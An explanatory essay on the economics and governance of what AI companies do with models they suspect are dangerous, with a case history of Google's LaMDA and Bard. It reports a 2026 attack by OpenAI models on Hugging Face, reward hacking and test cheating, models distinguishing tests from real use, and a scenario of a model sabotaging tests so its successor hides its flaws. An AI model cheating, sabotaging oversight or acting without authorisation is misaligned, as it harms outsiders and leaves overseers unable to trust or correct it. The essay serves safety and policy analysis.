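# Why AI companies keep running and studying models they suspect are dangerous

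## What a company can do with a model it suspects is dangerous

In July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, carried out an attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had shut down and encrypted one of them, an unreleased prototype, and cut off its researchers' access to it. The company kept selling another, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack.

An AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further, even without its maker's consent. The model acts only when someone loads the weights onto computers, which the industry calls hosting. What it can do then depends partly on containment, meaning technical limits on what it can reach, such as isolated machines and blocked internet access. So a company that finds signs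 of danger in a model has to decide who may hold the weights, who may run them, and what the running model can access. The danger may come from people, who could use the model to attack a hospital's computers or design a weapon, or from the model itself, which could do something nobody asked for.

### From deletion to publication

The most cautious thing a company can do is delete the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous, lists destroying the model among the last resorts, well past milder steps such as blocking particular users, capping the number of queries or switching off features. Nobody can steal or misuse a deleted model, and the model cannot act. But the company loses everything it might have earned or learned from the model and can get it back only by training again. It probably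 could, since the code and data normally survive, so deletion leaves the company able to make another model like it.

Companies have little financial reason to delete a model's weights, because storing them is cheap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public or puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a low-cost step and says it does not want to give up any options irreversibly. The text contains no exception for a model that proves dangerous.

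A company can seal a model by encrypting its weights and denying its own researchers access. While sealed, the model earns the company nothing and can do no harm unless a thief gets both the files and the key. Sealing is easy to choose because the company can reverse it at any time, but this also limits its value as a safeguard, since the model stays sealed only as long as the people with the key want it to.

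A company can let a few researchers study the model on isolated computers. But studying a model means running it, often in its most dangerous form. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off the refusals and filters that customers encounter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this as the reason the models in the July attack were running without its customer safeguards. Managers can stop a study at any time, but they cannot undo what the model has already done to someone else's systems.

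A company can use the model internally, on its own code, experiments and operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that internal use may become worth more than sales. Such a model multiplies the work of AI researchers, a laboratory's scarcest staff, and rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot buy. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before its release in 2023. But a model needs wide permissions to be useful as a researcher. It may need to read the company's code, start jobs on its computing clusters and change the systems that train other models. Staff can withdraw those permissions quickly, but they would still have to check the code the model wrote and the successors it helped to build for problems.

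A restricted release lets the company start earning money from outsiders. It can sell only to selected customers, sell everyone a version with some abilities blocked, or do both. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI planned to reserve its models' riskiest cyber and biological abilities for vetted organisations, which would receive versions with fewer safeguards. A company knows who its vetted customers are and can cut one off, but it depends on its vetting, on those customers keeping their accounts secure, and on filters that other users will try to get round.

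General release brings in the most revenue but also reaches the people most determined to misuse the model. As long as the company alone hosts the weights, it can still withdraw the model, but this gets harder with time. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate far more over a model that other firms have built into their services, because withdrawing it breaks those services, drives customers to competitors and damages the company's reputation.

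A company that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. Publishing may bring goodwill and wide adoption, and it lets outside researchers examine the model in more depth than any hosted service allows. But anyone who downloads the weights can train away the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the company cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude published models from their scheme for this reason. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, so every option short of deletion carries some risk of uncontrolled copies. The size of that risk depends mostly on the company's security.

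Deleting a model and publishing it are the two steps a company cannot undo. This may be part of why companies choose options in between, which let them change course later.

### What a company gives up with a model

Most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4 and a few cents for answering a single query. After training, nearly every sale helps to recover that money, and withdrawing the model saves only the cost of hosting it. But Anthropic writes that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number, and according to its *Model deprecations*, it retires old models to make room for new ones. A dangerous model is therefore fairly cheap to withdraw if the company has a better successor. The newest model is the most expensive to withdraw, and it is also the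 most likely to have abilities that its makers have not seen before.

A company can also study a model that misbehaves to learn how models go wrong. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise it in ways they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI gives the example of a program that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. A far more capable model can show the same tendency by cheating on a test. To find out which part of the training encouraged the cheating, a company has to go back over that training.

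A company that seals a model can still keep logs of what the model wrote and did. OpenAI's investigators drew on such logs in the summer of 2026. But the company needs the weights to run new experiments, such as testing whether the model still cheats when one condition of the task changes. It also needs them to compare the model with its successors, which Anthropic gives as one reason for preserving old models.

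A model's abilities can also survive in other models after the company seals it. The company can continue training from the weights, or it can use distillation, which means training a cheaper or newer model on a strong model's answers to a great many questions. It can then sell the second model without selling the first. If the successors already have the useful abilities, the company loses little by sealing the original, but sealing does little good if they inherited its faults too. OpenAI reported that it had also stopped training and running the models derived from its sealed prototype.

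*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), describes a worse route. A flawed model that helps build its successor could corrupt the training data or sabotage the tests, so that the next model has the same flaw and is better able to hide it. The report presents this as a scenario and does not claim that it has happened. The possibility gives a company a reason to care whether an internal model is flawed, even if no customer will ever see it.

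A company can gain prestige from a model without releasing it. Newsbomb's *Ξέφυγε η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a November 2026 investigation by the American news site Axios, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Announcements like these bring attention before other mathematicians have finished checking the work. They presumably also impress investors and the researchers whom the companies compete to hire, though nobody has measured the effect.

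### Misuse and unauthorised action

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A company deciding what to do with a single model deals mostly with the first two. In malicious use, a person intends the harm and the model supplies skill or speed. Malfunctions include unauthorised action, in which the model does something that neither its user nor its maker permitted, perhaps because that was the shortest way to finish its task.

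Misuse requires a person with access, so withholding release fairly directly limits who can ask the model for help with a crime. Some risk remains, since Stix and colleagues note that an employee could abuse privileged access or a foreign government could steal the weights. Even so, a few thousand staff are a much smaller pool than everyone who could use a publicly released model.

A model can take unauthorised action whenever it is running and has access to something it can affect. A company that keeps a model off the market but goes on using it therefore still faces this danger. The danger may even be greater when a model is used internally. Stix and colleagues reason that safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff will feel pressure to loosen them for their own work, and that a company has less incentive to polish a tool for employees than a product for customers. In 2025 they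 called this speculative because they lacked information about what companies did in private.

Pistillo and colleagues write that the real-world loss-of-control incidents in 2026 all began in internal deployment and involved all the leading companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems that internal use is riskier per hour than customer use. Companies run their newest models internally first, and in large numbers, so most incidents would probably start there anyway, and customers who noticed something odd might never report it. Release also adds danger, because customers connect the model to their own systems and supervise it unevenly. But the incidents do show that keeping a model unreleased is not enough to contain it.

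IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The remark is correct, but it also suits a company with models to sell, because it makes holding them back sound less useful. A better inference is that each danger needs its own remedy. Limits on customers address misuse. To address unauthorised action by the model, the company has to tighten containment and supervision or stop running it. Only sealing or deleting the model addresses both dangers.

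### Who decides

Researchers and engineers on duty make the fastest decisions, such as whether to stop a test that looks wrong. Since the July attack, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before a model is released, safety advisers review the test results. At OpenAI this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group, and at Anthropic it is the job of an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive usually makes the final decision on a launch, but the board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which received regular briefings on the restrictions that followed the attack. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit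 Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors.

The people with the most authority over a model see the least of it. Directors can block a launch, but they know mainly what executives and committees tell them. Researchers notice odd behaviour first but cannot block a launch, and even they see only a sample of what the model does. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human staff review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside the companies. Automated monitors handle most of the rest. Staff who lose an argument can resign or talk to the press. Axios drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom wanted the companies to stop training new models. It did not name the employees who feared that leaders would put profit before safety, so it is hard to judge how widely their colleagues agree.

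Many developers have tried to settle such arguments in advance with a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Typically, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Such a rule is useful because the company commits itself before it knows what it will have to give up.

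Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. So the company that writes the rules usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. The tests have also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a dangerous ability may not show up until later. These frameworks have focused more on release than on internal use, and in 2025 Stix and colleagues were still urging companies to extend them explicitly to models that only their own staff can run.

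## Why the firm's calculation differs from society's

A company that keeps a dangerous model weighs money it can more or less count on against a loss that will probably never happen. Let G be what the company gains by keeping the model instead of sealing it, M the cost of the model's safeguards, p the chance that the model causes a disaster, and W the most the company could lose in one. The expected loss is p times W, which is what the company would lose on average if it took the same gamble many times. If only money counts, the company should keep the model as long as G minus M is larger than p times W.

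A disaster also hurts people who own no part of the company. Let L be the total harm to them and the owners. Someone deciding for everyone would compare the same G minus M with p times L.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that G minus M is $20 billion, W is $500 billion and L is $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The company breaks even when p is 20/500, or 4 per cent. Society breaks even at 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, the company expects to lose $5 billion and gain $20 billion, so it keeps the model. Everyone together expects to lose $100 billion, even if nobody in the company is reckless or miscalculates.

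Society's limit is 20 times stricter because L is 20 times W. A more profitable model raises both limits but doesn't change the ratio between them. The same ratio leads the company to spend too little on safeguards. A measure that cuts p from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent is worth $2.5 billion to the company and $50 billion to society, so a company that counts only its own losses will reject it if it costs $10 billion.

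### Other people's gains, and the guess at p

Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. A hospital that pays $1 million for a model and saves $5 million with it gains $4 million, none of which goes to the company that made the model. Gains of this kind raise society's limit, and if they are large enough, the company is being too cautious. But only the improvement over the best safe alternative counts, and a model that stays inside the company does outsiders little direct good. Some of G may also be money that customers would otherwise have paid to a rival, which is a gain for the company but not for society as a whole.

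| What the decision-maker counts | Net gain | Possible loss | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own gain and loss | $20 billion | $500 billion | 4% |
| The company's gain and everyone's loss | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| The same, but half the gain comes from rivals | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| Everyone's loss, with $80 billion of gains to others | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1% |
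| Everyone's loss, with $380 billion of gains to others | $400 billion | $10 trillion | 4% |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have claimed that wide release also makes the future safer, because many people can then help society prepare for AI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). They compare this with road safety, where seat belts and traffic laws made cars safe enough for general use. By their argument, release would reduce L. The comparison works best for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from, as car crashes are, and is much weaker for a single enormous disaster.

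Nobody knows p, and there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate it. Suppose a company's managers think it 60 per cent likely that p is 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent likely that it is 10 per cent. The average is 4.06 per cent, just above the company's limit, so on these numbers the company should seal the model, but a manager who uses only the more likely figure will keep it.

Uncertainty also makes it valuable to study the model. If a study could settle which figure is right, the company would keep the model in the good case and seal it in the bad one. On average, that is worth $11.7 billion to the company, while sealing the model at once is worth nothing. So a company can have a good financial reason to keep running a model it suspects is dangerous. But researchers have to run the model to study it, and the company would again accept more risk than society would. It would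 accept up to a 2.3 per cent chance that the study itself causes the disaster, while society would accept only 0.06 per cent. The information is worth only $6 billion to society, because even the good case carries an expected harm of $10 billion. The study is worthless if the managers would keep the model whatever it found.

Governments have a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

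The people who estimate p inside a company often own shares in it, and their careers depend on its products. This could bias them without any dishonesty, because they may look harder for flaws in an alarming test than in a reassuring one. Competition would add a bias even if every estimate were honest. If five companies have similar models, the true p is 6 per cent, and each company has a one-in-five chance of wrongly putting it below 4 per cent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. The company that releases is the one with the lowest estimate, so its estimate is probably too low. This is a good argument for having outsiders make the estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one such scheme, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Outside assessors would judge how much existential risk a company incurs each month, and that risk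 would be capped at, for example, 1 per cent.

### What the company can lose

W is much smaller than L mainly because of limited liability. Shareholders in a corporation can lose no more than their shares are worth. The company must pay its victims, but only out of what it owns, and if that isn't enough, a bankruptcy court divides up what there is. If a company worth $500 billion does $10 trillion of harm, at least 95 per cent of the harm goes uncompensated. The victims would recover much less than $500 billion, because most of an AI company's value lies in the profits investors expect, and those would disappear with its reputation. The owners could lose the full value of their shares while the victims received no more than some cash, buildings and used chips.

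Managers could also die in a large enough disaster, so they have a personal stake that no law limits. But their lives and their families' lives are a tiny part of L.

Insurance could bring an outsider's estimate of p into the decision. If an insurer covered $10 billion of harm and put the chance of a claim at 1 per cent a year, it would have to charge at least $100 million a year, and it could demand better safeguards in return for a lower price. But insurers limit what they pay per policy and can exclude whole classes of risk, and no insurer could survive a claim for $10 trillion. If a risk is excluded, the company has to bear the loss itself, which makes it more careful, but it also loses the insurer's price as a warning.

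The fall in the company's own value is probably the largest part of W. If a company is worth $500 billion, a 10 per cent fall costs its owners $50 billion. But investors respond to expected losses of profit, which are not the same as the harm done to other people. Investors can also respond only to what they know, and a private company gets a new price only when it raises money or its shares change hands. This gives it some reason to keep quiet about a problem it finds in its own laboratory.

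Legal fines are small by comparison. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models that breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence, or that refuses to let officials evaluate a model. The maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, 3 per cent is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. Because the maximum is based on the previous year, it is a smaller share of current sales for a fast-growing company. If sales triple in a year, it falls to 1 per cent of current sales.

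California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has a far lower maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). A company with sales of $20 billion a year takes in that much every 26 minutes. Large developers face this penalty if they fail to publish required documents, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore a thousandth of the smallest financial loss that the law treats as a catastrophe.

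According to an analysis on the California Legislature site, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to a state office. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the law and that its liability provisions had been removed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares it with a stricter bill, which would have set penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, those penalties would be up to $100 million and $300 million, still small compared with a gain of $20 billion.

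Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says violations, including failure to hire an independent auditor, carry a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois law and New York's similar RAISE Act both expressly rule out private lawsuits under them. Victims would have to rely on older kinds of claim, such as negligence.

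Adding the $600 million European fine to W would move the company's break-even point from 4 per cent to 3.995 per cent. A fine of this size is too small to change a decision about a disaster. It may still affect decisions with less money at stake, such as whether to report an incident, because a company that hides one may be quite likely to get caught.

Lawsuits could cost more. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. His office complains in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself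 from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to the economist's objection that W is smaller than L. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. This remedy reduces G by taking away profits, and a court can order it after a small incident, without waiting for a disaster. A company that saw an even chance of losing the whole $20 billion would stop at a 2 per cent risk instead of 4 per cent. Fines would change the company's limit far less, but even with this remedy the company would tolerate 10 times as much risk as society would.

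### Racing against other companies

Competition makes sealing a model more expensive for the company. If customers switch permanently to a rival while the company holds a model back, sealing it might cost the company $60 billion instead of $20 billion. The company's limit then rises to 12 per cent, but society's stays the same because the extra $40 billion would go to one company or another anyway.

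Companies can also try to finish sooner by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a small model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. If it fails, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

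Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, that µ and e are both 1, and that there are two teams. If both choose a safety of 0.5, neither can do better by changing. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by 0.01, so it also loses 0.005. With both teams at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, safety is µ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, so with five teams safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

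The result depends heavily on e, how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If e is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a 60 per cent risk. Raising µ to 2, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, gives the same results. The risk is higher if every team can see how capable the others are, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. In that case, with µ and e at 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

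These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model assumes that teams choose their safety level once, cannot pause or change course afterwards, and compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. In reality, companies share the market and can adjust every few months as their rivals release new products. But the main mechanism, in which a team accepts a little more danger for a slightly better chance of coming first, does not depend on those details. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants also often chose the fast, unsafe option, even at the highest level of private risk tested. Such a game is only weak evidence about executives, who have lawyers, staff and far more to lose.

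### "If we don't, someone else will"

Executives often defend a release by saying that a rival will have the same ability within months. To include this in the break-even calculation, suppose a model would stay in use for two years, its danger is spread evenly over that time, and a rival will release an equivalent model after six months. Holding the model back then avoids only a quarter of the risk, so the company's limit rises from 4 per cent to 16 per cent, and society's from 0.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The argument does justify a higher limit, but if p is 1 per cent, society should still want the company to hold the model back.

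The argument also assumes that a disaster would ruin the company no matter whose model caused it. If a disaster would ruin only the company whose model caused it, a company that held back would avoid its whole expected loss, and its rival's plans would matter only because the rival would take its customers.

One reply is that a few months can be valuable, and that the leading company may have more time than it admits. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. He also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks slowing down could give safety research a year or two. Both estimates are judgements by people with a view on the matter, and a company in second or third place has no such lead.

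Another reply is that releasing a model may itself bring forward the rival model that was supposed to justify the release, because it shows competitors what is possible and lets them train on the model's answers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its advocates may overestimate what the winner gets. It rejects the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

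*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms can sustain restraint without government help. It models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and when the better of the firms' AI models gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The threat of a return to racing can help keep both firms slow.

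Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before the other responds. This reverses the 2013 model's finding about information. In that model, a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay in front, and no team can later punish another for racing because each chooses its safety only once. Real companies make these choices repeatedly, so the newer result seems more relevant to them. Under that result, secret internal models are a problem for competition as well as for safety.

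Theorists disagree about whether greater danger eventually makes firms stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. The paper is about rivalry between states, whose leaders may see coming second as an unlimited loss. Much of the disagreement is about how bad it is to lose. A company that comes second can still sell a good product, so the more hopeful result, in which enough danger makes players stop, is easier to believe for companies than for governments.

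Restraint by one company may still reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three companies during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. When all three race, they use half their computing power to make models more capable, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one company slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for this work from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve.

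In the same simulation, a racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay removes 8.3 per cent a month of hazard, compared with 0.25 per cent for the three companies acting together. Competition for customers accounts for 7.5 of that 8.3. But Gan assumed the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the speed of the race, then chose the strength of competition to match, so his assumptions partly determine the result. When he started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, competition for customers explained less than half of the gap in risk on average. The finding that one company's restraint does some good, but much less than a common rule, is more believable than any of the exact figures.

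Every leading company can point to its rivals to justify releasing a model, and each can be right about the others. But this is a better argument for rules that bind every company than for releasing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August 2026, after opposing the original. A company that expects to spend more on safeguards anyway has an interest in making its rivals spend more too. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that such rules could mainly protect companies that are already large.

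### Safety along the supply chain

Competition can also increase safety, at least among the businesses that build on a model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency loses money or reputation, but the provider loses nothing directly.

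The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, can pay for extra safety training, and competes for customers. The provider's spending makes every firm's chatbot safer, while a firm's spending makes only its own chatbot safer. Firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but never so much less that total safety falls.

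The competing firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value of its safety work. For example, a round of safety training might cost the provider $6 million and save the firms $10 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of that saving in higher fees, it gets $5 million and does not do the training. The firms would gain by paying for it together, but each one bargains separately. A legal minimum for safety raises spending in this model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

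Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. It has a single provider, identical firms and perfect enforcement, and it assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from the AI to drive the others out. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The results are similar in an extension that makes the provider liable for accidents. The model is therefore of little use in deciding whether a laboratory should seal a dangerous AI model. But it helps explain why companies may fix faults that annoy paying customers sooner than faults that threaten strangers, since customers don't pay higher fees to protect strangers.

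### Predictions

Nobody outside a company can observe p or W, and almost any decision looks rational if one can choose p afterwards. So the model is easier to test by comparing decisions than by examining them one at a time. For example, one could compare a company's decisions about two of its AI systems, or decisions about similar dangers with and without a close rival.

If companies respond mainly to their own losses, they are likely to act fastest when a model embarrasses them, upsets paying customers or exposes them to a lawsuit. They will probably act more slowly on a danger to outsiders that only their own researchers can see, even if the researchers think it is greater. They will probably find it easiest to give up a model that earns little or has a successor ready. A company with a clear lead is likely to hold models back more often than one whose rival has just announced something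 similar. A company that restricts a dangerous model is likely to keep studying it and using it internally.

Fines should make little difference to whether companies stop, though they may affect how much companies report. The California and Illinois penalties did not yet apply from 2021 to 2025, so that period can serve as a baseline. If companies became much more willing to seal models in 2026, something larger than the fines must have caused the change.

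If the optimism argument is right, a company's executives and large shareholders should give lower estimates of the danger than the staff who run the tests. But safety researchers choose their jobs partly because they worry about AI, so a gap would not show which group is biased.

The best evidence against this account would be a company that gave up a large, certain income to protect outsiders, even though a rival was already selling the same ability and no lawsuit or public scandal was forcing the company to act.

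## Google's LaMDA and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2021 to 2023

Google had a working chatbot by 2020 but did not open one to the general public until March 2023, largely because it feared for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same fear pushed Google toward a release, because a company famous for its AI research seemed to be falling behind. Microsoft and Anthropic faced similar choices in these years. Companies at the time worried mostly about insults, invented facts and bad advice, but by 2026 they were deciding what to do with models that had broken into other companies' computers.

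### Why Google held LaMDA back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, began building a chatbot, first called Meena, as a side project around 2018. Google published a research paper on it in 2020. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model, GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, they said the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

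Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open it to outside researchers, to build it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives let the Assistant team experiment with LaMDA but went no further. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, presented two recorded conversations at Google's annual conference, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Using recordings let Google publicize the chatbot without giving outsiders access to it.

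Pichai asked the two men to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots to the public the next year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Some Google staff remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May but dropped the idea when his claims began to cause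 arguments inside the company. Current and former employees told the Journal that such episodes left executives worried that a public chatbot could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought, said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023) that Google had not been cautious at all and was unwilling to undermine its existing business. Suleyman ran a competing chatbot company by then, which is a reason to discount his view, but his explanation makes financial sense. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on an advertisement. Google may therefore have had little to gain from releasing LaMDA until a rival threatened to take searches from Google. Its safety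 principles and its advertising revenue both gave it reasons to hold back, so its refusals to release LaMDA cannot alone show which mattered more.

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders had to defend the policy to their staff. Entrepreneur reports that an employee asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that LaMDA had existed for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company ran much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively. Pichai said that Google needed to be "bold and responsible" and had a lot planned for 2023, according to Newsio (2022), which carried CNBC's account of the meeting.

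Dean was right that an invented answer would hurt Google more than OpenAI, because people expect correct answers from Google's search engine. OpenAI's Sam Altman could tell ChatGPT's users that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important, which Google could not say so easily. But that argument is about harm to Google, and bad medical advice harms a reader equally whichever company's chatbot gives it. A company that holds back a chatbot to protect its reputation will release it once waiting hurts its reputation more. Lemoine had already predicted this in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, saying that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA".

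### Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai pushed for faster product reviews. Google planned a fast-track process called the Green Lane and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take in releasing AI. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine, Google announced Bard. The chatbot drew in part on De Freitas and Shazeer's work, and only testers could use it at first. Google said there was so much excitement that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

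Two days later Reuters pointed out a mistake in Google's own advertisement for Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers using a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 per cent that day, which took about $100 billion off its market value.

The mistake was probably not the only cause. Google's presentation in Paris the same day had failed to impress, and Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, so investors were presumably worried about the search business as well. Even so, a mistake that hurt nobody set off a loss more than ten times as large as a fine of 3 per cent of Alphabet's sales, which is now the EU AI Act's ceiling for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models.

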